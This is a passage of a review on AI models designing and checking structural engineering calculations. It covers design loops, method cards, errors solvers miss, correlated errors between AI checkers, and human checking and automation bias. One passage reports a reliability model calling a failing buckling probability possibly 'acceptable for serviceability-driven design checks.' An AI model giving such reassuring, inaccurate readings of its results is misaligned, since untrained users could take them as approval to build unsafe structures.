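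Jiang and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on who decides whether a design passes. But their experiment both replaced a program with a language model and removed the solver's results. The model had to tell from dimensions alone how far a tall building would sway, which no experienced engineer would try to do without a calculation. Separating the two effects would have required giving the same model the solver's demands alongside the limits, which the researchers did not do.

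Such a judge would probably do far better, since it would only have to compare pairs of numbers. It might still make mistakes, as Yang and Wang saw Opus 5 accept impossible loads after its own code had printed a lower limit. The general-purpose agents in the main comparison come closest to the missing condition, because they could see the solver's margins and still made their own decisions. Claude Code's 86.9% with GLM 5.2 Fast suggests that a model with access to the results can often recognise a passing design. The judge therefore seems to fail mostly because it lacks access to the physics.

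The drop in the share of good designs from 77.78% to 20.56% also has two causes. The judge sometimes accepts a bad design, which ends the search too early, and sometimes identifies the wrong fault, which misdirects the next repair. Such misdirected repairs used 44% of the evaluations.

The finding is still useful because many people check designs this way. When someone pastes a finished design into a chatbot and asks whether it complies with the code, the chatbot is acting as the same judge and lacks the same information. On these buildings, more than half of its approvals would have been wrong.

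The program's false share is 0% by definition, because the same program was used to accept designs and to judge whether accepting them was correct. The main comparison applied wider checks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the program accepted 356 of PE-Loop's 390 designs, but only 139 of those passed every check. The other 217, or 61% of the accepted designs, failed at least one check outside the loop.

### Rules outside the loop

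Most of those failures came from one rule in the Chinese codes, which requires a beam's clear span, the distance between the faces of its columns, to be at least four times its depth. Short, deep beams tend to fail suddenly in shear during an earthquake. Jiang and colleagues call designs that break the rule unbuildable, although a contractor could cast such a beam.

PE-Loop did not include this rule, and its repairs could break it. When a design fails a limit, PE-Loop first thickens the columns. In these buildings, wider columns make the beams deeper and shorten their clear span. With columns 6 metres apart and 1.45 metres wide, the standard beam is 1.16 metres deep and has a clear span of 4.55 metres. The ratio of span to depth is then 3.9, which breaks the rule, even though the building sways less and its margins improve.

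For every system, between 43% and 72% of the designs that passed the program's checks on the 59 easier buildings broke the beam rule, and PE-Loop was the worst. Shallower beams would have eliminated all but three of its 126 violations.

The researchers then built the rule into the loop and ran the 130 harder buildings again with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The share of designs passing the program's checks fell from 91.3% to 61.5%, because many earlier passes had relied on columns too thick for the rule. The share passing all checks rose from 35.6% to 45.4%, the highest in the study. The designs also used about a tenth less concrete. The designs improved even though the pass rate on the program's checks fell, so comparing pass rates between two systems is misleading unless both apply the same rules.

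Jiang and colleagues built a reference collection from 86 design codes, but the beam rule is the only rule on member proportions that they turned into a check. They also considered a minimum column width and a limit on how heavily columns may be compressed, but used neither. They left out the compression limit because their checking program does not receive the forces in individual members.

That omission matters more than the beam rule. The limits inside the loop mostly concern the building as a whole, such as how far each storey sways, how much the plan twists, and how stiffness changes from one storey to the next. None of the limits the paper lists compares the bending moment in a particular beam, or the force in a particular column, with what that part can bear. They include no equivalent of the central step for the floor beam, the comparison of 160 kNm with 315 kNm. The researchers call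 the designs schematic and state that the certificate does not concern a building's safety.

Testing a design under simulated earthquake and wind is better than testing it only against the checks that shaped it. But the simulations use the same physical model of the building as the loop does, with elastic behaviour, one horizontal direction and, for the earthquake, one recorded motion per design. If that model has the wrong stiffness or mass, the loop and the later check will be wrong in the same way. By the standard of the worked example, this is recomputing from the listed inputs with a different load, not independent recomputation. Jiang and colleagues name validation with a separate solver as the next step.

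### Method cards for foundations

A loop determines whether the numbers pass, but an engineer also has to know which formula produced them. *GeoMCP* (Bekele, 2026) addresses this problem for foundations. Several published methods estimate how much load the soil under a foundation can bear, and their formulas differ in small ways. A model asked to use Meyerhof's method may write code that contains a factor from Terzaghi's, and the code will produce a plausible answer without an error message.

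Bekele calls GeoMCP's readable method files method cards. Each card lists a method's equations, units, sources, assumptions and range of use, as well as its variants for foundations of different shapes. When a user describes a problem, the model follows written guidance to classify it, choose a card and supply the inputs. The fixed program checks the units before it calculates anything. It rejects the addition of a pressure to a length, and it converts an angle from degrees to radians when the card requires radians. It then returns the result with every intermediate value.

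This would have caught the floor beam's load in kN instead of kN/m. It cannot catch a wrong factor that has no units, and the card that the paper prints as an example seems to contain one. The card bears the title of Terzaghi's theory and cites Terzaghi's book of 1943. It calculates N_q, the factor applied to the weight of the soil beside the foundation, as

N_q = e^(π tan φ) × tan²(45° + φ/2)

where φ is the soil's angle of friction. At 30 degrees this gives 18.4, whereas Terzaghi's own theory gives about 22.5. The formula on the card is the one that Eurocode 7, the European code for foundations, suggests. In this instance the lower factor errs on the safe side. The mismatch is easy to find because the card shows the formula next to its source, which is a clear advantage over a spreadsheet, but someone who knows the original method still has to look.

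Bekele's validation example is a strip foundation under a four-storey concrete building. Eurocode 7 allows three ways of applying the safety factors, and for these GeoMCP calculated required widths of 1.497, 1.211 and 1.738 metres. The published answers are 1.50, 1.21 and 1.74 metres. The calculated resistances agreed within 0.012%.

The example also gives two different depths for the groundwater. In the text it is 1.5 metres below the surface, level with the base of the foundation, but in a figure it is 2.5 metres down. The depth affects the design because soil below the water table bears less load. Bekele had to use the figure's value to reproduce the published widths. GeoMCP would have calculated just as exactly from the wrong depth, and an engineer on a real site has no published answer to show which document is right.

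One example can confirm that a card's arithmetic is correct, but it cannot show how often the model chooses the right card or takes the right soil values from a site report. Bekele did not measure either. The model's output in the example did include a note that nobody had checked settlement, which would need further cards. Bekele expects misread soil conditions to carry through to the results, and warns that a polished report full of citations may discourage review. Bekele calls independent checking essential even when every intermediate value is shown.

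### Errors that a correct solver lets through

Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *StructureClaw*, measured how often the solver receives the wrong structure. They gave nine models 50 fully specified analysis tasks, three times each, and compared the results with reference structures. To count as a match, a structure needed the right nodes, members, supports, section properties and loads. The models worked once with general instructions and once with specialised guidance for each type of structure:

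| Stage reached | General instructions | Specialised guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a structural model | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Ran the analysis | 63.4% | 92.3% |
| Structure matched the reference | 25.0% | 84.1% |
| Solver results matched too | 24.4% | 83.6% |

The last two rows show that, with general instructions, 329 of the 337 runs with the right structure also had the right results. Many more runs failed earlier, since 856 completed an analysis but at most 337 of them analysed the intended structure. The matching was strict, and an engineer might have accepted some of the rejected structures, such as one with an extra node in the middle of a beam. Even so, the rise from 25.0% to 84.1% shows that much of the problem lay in how the models described the structures, and that better guidance can remove most of it.

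Working from drawings was harder. Six combinations of AI models identified the type of structure correctly in 79.8% of attempts, but produced a correct structural model in only 53.5%. Recognising a portal frame is easier than recording where each support is and which movements it prevents.

Qin and colleagues also tested requests with missing or contradictory information. The AI models asked for clarification in 95.8% of the cases that called for it, and held back the analysis in 97.9% of the cases where they should have. The system helps by checking that the analysis model is complete before the solver can run, but this check can only detect missing entries, not incorrect ones.

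*Vibe Building* excluded misreadings of the brief from its scores to keep them separate from mistakes in design. When a brief came as a sketch or photograph, the model had to infer the building's shape, but the solver tested the design on the true shape. In practice, the computer would have no separate record of the true shape, so the solver would analyse whatever shape the model had inferred.

*Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* describes agents that modeled ten irregular frames for the program SAP2000, ten times each. In 90% of the attempts, the results were within 1% of those from a hand-built model. Programs checked the geometry along the way, for example that every beam ended at an existing node. These checks did not catch columns that had been given the properties of beams, missing loads, or loads that were not in the brief.

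A missing load is especially dangerous in a loop because it raises the calculated margins. If the model leaves out the weight of the people and furniture on the floor beam, the design load falls from 20 to 5 kN/m and the moment from 160 to 40 kNm. The margin in bending rises from 0.49 to 0.87. The program accepts the beam, and a loop that also tries to save material will then choose a lighter one.

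Misread geometry is easier to see than a missing load, provided someone looks. When the same researchers asked GPT-5.4 to write the whole input by itself, it once turned an atrium three bays wide into an opening across all five bays of the building. A picture of the frame makes that error obvious, but it shows a missing load only if the engineer turns on the display of loads.

Errors can also enter after the solver has finished. In *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, only the solver produces numbers, and a language model then explains them. In the paper's main example, a slender steel column has a probability of buckling of about 1 in 258. The model correctly reports that this misses the Eurocode target for preventing collapse, which corresponds to about 1 in 14,000, but adds that the result "may be acceptable for serviceability-driven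 design checks". Those checks cover problems such as sagging and vibration, whereas buckling can bring down whatever the column supports. The solver's number was correct, but the system is meant to help users without training in structural reliability, and they could take the explanation as approval to build.

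## Studies of AI as a second checker

A solver cannot detect a missing load or an incorrect support, so something else has to check the description of the structure. Asking a second language model to do this takes minutes and costs very little. But both models may have learned the same mistakes, and the second may then approve the first model's errors.

Most studies of AI as a second checker have tested models on exam questions, short texts, software and scientific papers rather than engineering calculations. The closest match is a study of radiation doses for cancer treatment, in which models checked someone else's calculations.

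### What a second check is worth

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 5% of an office's calculations are wrong and that a check catches 80% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 calculations, 50 are wrong and 10 of those get past the first check. If a second check catches 80% of the 10, only 2 remain, or 0.2% of all calculations:

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002

This assumes that the two checks are independent, so that the second is as good at catching errors the first missed as it is at catching any others. Often it won't be. The errors that the first checker missed tend to be the difficult ones, and a second checker with similar training may miss them for the same reason. If it misses 60% of them, 6 wrong calculations remain, or 0.6%:

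0.05 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.006

The second check still removes 4 of the 10 errors, but it leaves 6, three times as many as the office expected. Testing the second checker alone would not reveal the problem, because it could catch 80% of all errors in both cases. Someone has to give both checkers the same errors and count how many they both miss.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. The researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They left out other questions because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs of the 71 models tested on it agreed 60% of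 the time on average. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Kim and colleagues examined which pairs of models had errors that coincided most. Coming from the same company raised the rate by 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. A shared architecture added another 8 points on the second set. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate on the first set rose by about 14 points, to 74%. An office that picks the two best models from different companies may therefore get less independence than it expects.

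These are associations, and their causes are less certain. Models from one developer probably share training data and methods. For accurate models, Kim and colleagues point to research suggesting that different models come to represent information in similar ways. A simpler explanation is that accurate models make few random errors, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a plausible wrong answer. In some cases the official answer may be wrong, and two models counted as making the same error are then both right.

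Models with different brand names aren't necessarily different. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly a panel of nine models from seven families tended to err on the same items. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Across all pairs of models, the correlation between errors averaged 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

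A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. If each vote has variance s², the average of n independent votes has variance s²/n. When every pair of votes has correlation r, the average of k votes has the larger variance s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.391 between judges, two judges count as 1.44 independent votes and nine count as n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because n can never exceed 1/r, or about 2.6.

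If two checkers each miss a share m of the errors and their misses have correlation r, the second misses m + r(1 − m) of the errors the first missed. The 60% in the earlier example corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. With Kohli's correlation of 0.391, the share would be 51%, and about 0.5% of the calculations would still be wrong after both checks.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Using models from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.389 between model families and about 0.44 within them, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

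People often disagree about what a sentence implies, so some of these errors are defensible readings. This is less of a problem when checking a bending moment. The panel also included older models such as GPT-4o, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar pattern in models from autumn 2026. They compared Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text, with three language models on grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. More capable models from the same developers also made the same errors. Some of this agreement may come from unstated marking conventions, since Jev and the language models all graded more strictly than the human raters on most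 of the rating scales.

### The same model again, or a different one

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: short programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song compared several kinds of review over 900 sessions:

| Type of review | Who reviews | What the reviewer sees | Errors found per review |
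|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | Same model, same conversation | The work and the conversation that produced it | 28% |
| Repeated self-review | Same model, second pass in that conversation | The same, plus its first review | 23% |
| Sub-agent review | Same model, new session | The work and the original request | 22% |
| Cross-context review | Same model, new session | Only the work | 27% |
| Cross-model review | One of three other models | The work, with or without the request | 20% to 40% |

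The best cross-model reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the worst was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and older model from Google.

The main comparison was between two pairs of reviews. One cross-context review and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two cross-context reviews found 64 (42.7%). The first cross-context review found 56 errors. A second review by the same model found only 8 more, while GPT-5.4 found 29 more.

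The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using two different models. One GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two same-model reviews together. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, one same-model review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 82 of 145 errors, and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

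The two models also tended to miss some of the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all 150 errors, but 69% of those that the cross-context review had missed. Both missed the same 65 errors.

Song's figures are rough because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors by line number and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The reported pairing was also among the best of several. Other combinations of runs gave 44.7% or more for the mixed pair and as little as 30.0% for the same-model pair, though the mixed pairs still did better overall.

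The checker's capability also matters in mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4, a comparatively weak checker, could not identify the errors in stronger models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own answers than in those of the other two models. The checker should therefore be a different model from the designer's and at least as capable. Using a weaker model to save money defeats much of the purpose of a second check.

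### Planted errors in scientific papers

The numbers, text and figures in a scientific paper have to agree, as they do in a calculation package. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the results. Two models wrote reviews and detected 12.1% of the errors. Adding a one-sentence instruction to cross-check the numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%. About half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

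Both models were older open-weight ones, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, so the detection rates are weak evidence about current models. The near-doubling from a single sentence is more useful, because it suggests that a model asked for a general review leaves much of the checking undone.

Newer models found far more errors when Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, the best result for a single system, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Song's reviewers also did badly on missing functions, finding about a fifth of them at best. The floor beam's missing buckling check is also an omission.

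Kohli and Litvak combined opinions differently, so the jump from 71 to 93 does not necessarily contradict Kohli's finding that more judges add almost nothing. Kohli used majority votes, in which a lone correct judge was outvoted, whereas Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it. Litvak's method is closer to what an office needs because, for safety, one good objection should be enough to stop a design.

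However, false alarms accumulate in the same way. If each of ten independent checkers wrongly flags 4% of correct calculations, about a third of correct calculations will receive at least one false flag (1 − 0.96¹⁰). GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors in Litvak's ten papers, but an engineer would have to read all 512 of its comments to find them, and nobody determined how many of the other comments were justified.

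More thorough checking methods help too. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one system caught 91.1% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers by writing and running its own Python checks. Google's Paper Assistant Tool takes a model through many more steps than an ordinary review. According to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), it found 89.7% of 29 known errors in equations and proofs, while a single request to a model found just over half. By contrast, the AI judge in *Vibe Building* had no calculated results to use.

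### Checking a colleague's dose calculation

Medical physicists calculate how much radiation a machine must deliver to a patient, and a second person or program checks the result before treatment. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on this check. In one version, the model saw a colleague's worksheet with every step, and in the other it saw only the same inputs and the final result. Half of the calculations were correct, and each of the others contained one planted error.

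Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors in both versions and wrongly flagged no more than 4% of the correct calculations. Most of the errors were large, which made them easier to find. But Nusrat estimates that a checker who did no calculations would have caught only 37% of the errors at a similar false-alarm rate, so the models must have done calculations.

How useful an alarm is depends on how common errors are. With these rates and 5% of calculations wrong, 1,000 calculations would produce about 48 true alarms and 38 false ones. If only 1% were wrong, there would be about 10 true alarms and 40 false ones, and people may stop investigating alarms if they find that four in five are false. Four weaker models raised more false alarms when they saw only the result, and Nusrat calculates that at most 9% of their alarms in that case would be real.

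Nusrat also tested one omission in more detail, using 20 calculations that left out a correction for the distance between the radiation source and the point that receives the dose. In one example, the omission changed the result by 3%, which is small enough to look plausible but three times the permitted difference. The three best models in this test caught the omission in all 20 calculations. Three weaker models each accepted 16 to 18 of them. One of these, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, had applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations.

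A designer could easily make an omission like this and a checker could easily miss it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the same correction in 19 of 20 calculations it did itself. If one of the three weaker models had checked those calculations and accepted them as often as it accepted the planted worksheets, it would have missed the error about eight times in ten.

Even a strong model sometimes approved results that lacked the correction. Claude Opus 5.5 applied it in all 20 of its own calculations, but accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results when it was shown only the colleague's final number. Yang and Wang similarly found that models calculated a beam's limit correctly and then accepted a load above it. A simple remedy would be to have the model do its own calculation without seeing the colleague's number, and have an ordinary program compare the two results. This would have exposed all 20 errors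 if the rest of Opus 5.5's working was right.

### When the human solution is wrong

The best evidence for AI checkers comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study with a different purpose. The researchers collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

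At first, Chandra and colleagues thought that Astra had got several more wrong. When they examined these answers with the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. Every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Yale, found that many apparent model errors in physics tests came from faults in the tests themselves. Experts examined 308 apparent errors, most of them on questions where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt according to the official marking. They attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the marking and only 19 to the model. The 194 include questions with a missing assumption as well as plainly wrong reference answers. In *MedPhysBench*, too, four of the nine answers marked wrong for the best models followed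 the official guidance on radiation shielding more closely than Nusrat's questions did.

Gerstmayr and colleagues, whose best model also exposed mistakes in the experts' solutions, suggest comparing simulations that models build independently, possibly in different programs.

In all of these cases, the model solved the problem itself, and people then investigated why its answer differed from the reference. This recomputation avoids the risk that a fluent but wrong derivation will persuade the checker. However, the researchers would have missed any mistake that the model and the expert shared, because they counted matching answers as correct and didn't look at them again.

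### What carries over to engineering calculations

The arithmetic of two checks applies to any pair of checkers, human or AI, and people also make the same errors as one another. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the 1986 Knight-Leveson experiment, in which programs that people wrote separately to the same specification failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. Later researchers traced many such shared faults to ambiguities and gaps in the specification, though one found that using several versions could still improve reliability.

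Kohli's 2.18 votes come from pairs of sentences and Song's 56.7% from programs and documents in Korean, so neither figure predicts how many errors two models would catch in a foundation design. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones designers make.

Agreement between two models is stronger evidence for a calculation than for a multiple-choice answer, because two models can easily pick the same wrong option out of three by chance but will rarely get the same wrong bending moment that way. If both get 160 kNm for the floor beam, either the answer is right or they share a wrong formula, assumption or input.

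Models often missed omissions, so a second model could easily overlook the floor beam's missing buckling check. It should therefore receive a list of the required checks along with the calculation. It also needs the client's brief to have any chance of finding the wrong building use. Nusrat planted no errors in the inputs, so the detection rates in *MedPhysBench* do not show how well models find an input error like this one.

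An office could measure how often its two checkers miss the same errors by giving both of them old calculations with known errors. It would need many of these, because if the first checker catches 80%, 150 wrong calculations leave only 30 misses on which to judge the second. Repeating the test from time to time would also be wise, given the sudden change in Opus 5.

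## Surveys and experiments on people as checkers

A model that misses a third of planted errors may still be a better checker than the engineer it would replace. To judge that, an office needs to know how many errors people catch. Researchers have rarely measured this, and much of the work on structural design goes back to a small group in Australia in the 1980s.

### Three kinds of check

In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) studied three ways of checking a design. In self-checking, designers go over their own work. In an independent detailed check, another engineer goes through the calculation. In an overview check, an engineer only judges whether the result as a whole looks right.

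*Checking Models in Structural Design* used a reassessment of engineering undergraduates' exam answers to study self-checking, and surveys of practising engineers to study the other two kinds of check. It proposed fairly simple mathematical models of how the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience affect each kind. The paper describes its data as limited and its results as preliminary. Exam answers are also an odd stand-in for office work, since students have little time and no building depends on their answers.

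Researchers can't deliberately introduce errors into real buildings to study collapses, so the two researchers also simulated the design of a rafter in a steel portal frame, a frame common in warehouses. Checks that caught between 60% and 90% of the errors improved reliability the most, and two separate checks often nearly eliminated failures from human error.

The 60% to 90% range is the share of errors caught that worked best in the simulation, and nobody measured it among human checkers in an office. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of errors would still leave 16% in place. If two such checks prevent nearly all failures, many of the remaining errors are presumably harmless, for instance because they make the rafter stronger than necessary.

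### Which slips a designer notices

In *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, Stewart (1992) splits the design of a concrete floor beam into 11 steps, such as reading a deflection limit from a table, calculating the load and choosing the steel bars. At most of these steps, the computer draws a random number and inserts an error if the number falls below the error rate for that kind of step. The error rate is 1.3% for a single operation, such as adding two numbers, and grows in proportion to the number of operations. It is also 1.3% for reading a value from a table, and 2% for reading a chart.

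The simulated designer reworks earlier steps whenever a result looks unreasonable. This raises the share of error-free designs from 86% to 93%, but it works much better for some slips than for others. For a beam spanning 10 metres, the results were:

| Kind of step | Errors per 1,000 designs before reworking | After reworking | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 205 | 27 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
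| Reading a table | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing bars from a table | 12 | 12 | 1% |

A slip in a calculation or a chart can make the result wrong by several orders of magnitude, which the designer notices, but a misread table tends to give a plausible number that is easier to miss. The floor beam's two unit errors differed in the same way.

The error rates for single steps are fairly reliable because they come from surveys of students and engineers. The shares removed are less reliable because they depend on what Stewart assumed a designer would find unreasonable, such as a beam more than 50% deeper or shallower than the correct one. Stewart calls such limits highly subjective. The simulated designer also never leaves out a required step, so the results don't show how often people notice a missing buckling check.

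A design with one remaining error was about 50 times as likely to fail as an error-free one. Only 7% of the designs contained any error at that stage, but they accounted for roughly four-fifths of the total probability of failure.

A later simulation, *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014), added a second person. In its model of a Dutch concrete office building, 78% of designs were free of errors without any check, 85% after the designer's own check and 89% after a superior had also checked the result. The superior therefore corrected only about a quarter of the remaining flawed designs, but the probability of failure fell by a factor of three to five because the superior caught nearly all the designs with far too little steel. De Haan's earlier thesis on the method, *The design of a human reliability assessment method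 for structural engineering* (2012), put the factor at 2.4 to 4.

The designer's experience made much less difference. It raised the share of error-free designs from 89% to 92% and hardly changed the probability of failure. De Haan and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of the design task. They also warn that the error rates they fed into the model are quite subjective, so the results can only be used to rank ways of working.

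### How engineers say they find mistakes

Interviews have the advantage of starting from real mistakes. Of the 87 cases in Hanson's interviews with structural engineers, 67 were specific incidents and 20 were typical problems. In 28 of the 67 incidents, the engineers found the mistake in their own work. In the other 39, they found it in someone else's work or someone else found it in theirs. Hanson takes this as support for having a second person check the work, but acknowledges that experienced engineers spend more time reviewing and that people may not like to talk about their own mistakes.

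These interviews give only a poor estimate of how often checking fails. The closest measure is the 14 problems found only during or after construction, which leaves out errors that nobody has found. Engineers may also remember a mistake on a building site better than one that a colleague quickly corrected.

The interviews are more useful as a source of quick checks, which Hanson condensed into ten questions. Several are suited to catching errors that a solver lets through. One is whether the building weighs what the engineer expects. To answer it, the engineer adds up the vertical support forces from the analysis and compares the total with a separate estimate of the load. The floor beam's two supports should carry 160 kN in total, but they would carry only 40 kN if the model had left out the people and furniture. The estimate has to come from the brief, because a total taken from the model's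 own list of loads would match even if the list were incomplete.

An engineer can also check whether the bending moments look as expected. If the diagram shows a moment at the foot of a column that should be free to rotate there, the support has been modeled incorrectly. An engineer can see this in a few seconds without repeating any of the analysis.

The tenth question, whether the main members are about the same size as those in similar projects, is more controversial. An article on risk management in STRUCTURE magazine describes it as surprising that a government-funded researcher suggested checking computations against other projects' drawings. The objection is that people hold on to old solutions, especially successful ones, and dismiss alternatives too quickly. The article does not name the researcher, but the advice matches Hanson's, and the US National Science Foundation paid for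 the interviews.

If the new beam is half the depth of the beams in ten similar buildings, someone should find out why. The engineer learns much less from a matching depth, because the new building may have a different use or a longer span.

### Sixteen engineers and one building

Independent recomputation relies on two competent engineers getting about the same answer, or at least finding out why they don't. Two correct calculations for the floor beam differed by 1%, but whole buildings leave much more room for judgement.

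In *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings*, 16 Swedish structural engineers checked the same five-storey concrete building, a task that included working out how the loads travel down to the ground. Although the task was fairly well defined, the highest figure for the load on one column was three times the lowest.

If the highest figure was right, an engineer who used the lowest would have designed the column for a third of its load, and safety factors of 1.35 and 1.5 cannot cover a difference that large. The gap between the highest and lowest figures exaggerates how far two typical engineers would disagree, and this was a preliminary design, which engineers normally refine later. Bürge and Schneider (1994), in *Variability in Professional Design*, had earlier studied such variation by giving 32 experienced engineers a relatively simple structure to analyse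 and reinforce.

The Swedish result means that an engineer who gets two different column loads from two runs of a model might also have got different loads from two colleagues. For the same reason, a disagreement between an engineer and a model does not show which of them is wrong. The engineer has to compare the assumptions behind both numbers, for example about how much floor each column supports, before either number is of much use.

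### When a model has already done the work

In Stewart's simulation, reworking odd results removed nearly three-quarters of the designer's slips before anyone else saw the design. An engineer who asks a model for a calculation loses this check, because they do not carry out the steps and cannot notice an odd figure along the way. Their review of the model's work is then the first human check instead of the second.

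It may also be a weaker check, because the engineer sees an answer before forming one. In the example of the floor beam with the deflection formula for clamped ends, engineers who calculate the deflection themselves have to choose a formula, which makes them think about how the supports hold the beam. If they instead read "3.2 mm, limit 22.2 mm, passes", they only have to decide whether anything looks wrong, and nothing in that line suggests an error.

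Psychologists call part of this anchoring, meaning that people's judgements stay close to the first figure they see. Effort also matters, because accepting an answer takes less work than replacing it. Both problems predate AI. Survey researchers have long known that people reviewing an already coded answer tend to leave mistakes uncorrected. When the answer comes from a machine, the problem is called automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

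*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants recruited online in the United States. They looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves and planted errors in some of them.

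Beck and colleagues randomly varied three conditions. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants could also earn a small bonus if they scored in the top tenth for accuracy.

Only the first condition made a clear difference. People who had to supply the correct value rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy was still slightly higher (68% compared with 66%) because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. Missing more errors in return for fewer false alarms is a bad result for a safety check, since a missed error in a beam usually does far more harm than a false alarm. An office could avoid this by letting reviewers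 flag a doubtful line without correcting it.

People who liked AI also missed more errors than those who were sceptical. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. Fewer than half of the participants had answered the attitude survey, which took place at least a week earlier.

The participants' success depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values from the wrong row or column, which they could find by looking at the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the written rules about which emissions count, less than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The 31% figure is rough because it probably comes from a single table. But the wrong deflection formula is a similar error, since every digit in it is right.

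Every participant in the experiment saw a suggestion labeled as coming from AI, so the results don't show how many errors they would have made reading the tables unaided, or whether they would have trusted a colleague's suggestion as much.

### Students correcting ChatGPT

Few researchers have asked engineers to review calculations written by AI. In the closest study, *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) gave 30 students in a power engineering course at Georgia Tech an exam question with a wrong solution by ChatGPT, using the o1 model. The students, mostly final-year undergraduates or first-year graduate students, had to find, explain and correct the errors.

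The problem concerned a load that uses a steady 50 watts. It also exchanges reactive power with the supply, which flows back and forth without doing useful work and varies here between −36 and 60 units. The designer chooses an inductor that stays connected and a capacitor that a switch can connect when needed. Together they should cancel as much of the reactive power as possible in the worst case. If Q is what remains, the power factor, a measure of how well the circuit uses the supply, is

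50 / √(50² + Q²)

o1 chose parts that cancel the reactive power exactly at the two ends of the range. That sounds sensible, but it leaves 48 units in the middle and a power factor of 0.72. The best design cancels it a quarter of the way in from each end, at −12 and 36. No more than 24 units then remain anywhere, and the power factor never falls below 0.90.

Most of o1's arithmetic was correct, given its strategy. The solution contained two further errors: a wrong range for the remaining reactive power and a claim that no better design was possible with these parts. Eleven students found all three errors, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. The students knew from the exam that there were errors to find, a hint that an engineer reviewing a calculation in an office does not have.

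Students had done much better in 2023 at checking the older GPT-4's solution to a similar problem. That solution contained nearly a dozen serious errors, including a result that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two classes had different students and different problems, and because "nearly all" is a looser standard than three out of three. Talkington and Molzahn still give a convincing explanation for the drop, which is that the newer model's main mistake was a subtle error of logic of the kind students make themselves.

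One student worked the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, as advice on independent checking recommends. The student got the same wrong answer as o1 and then did not know how to proceed. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a person and a model can make the same error, just as two models can.

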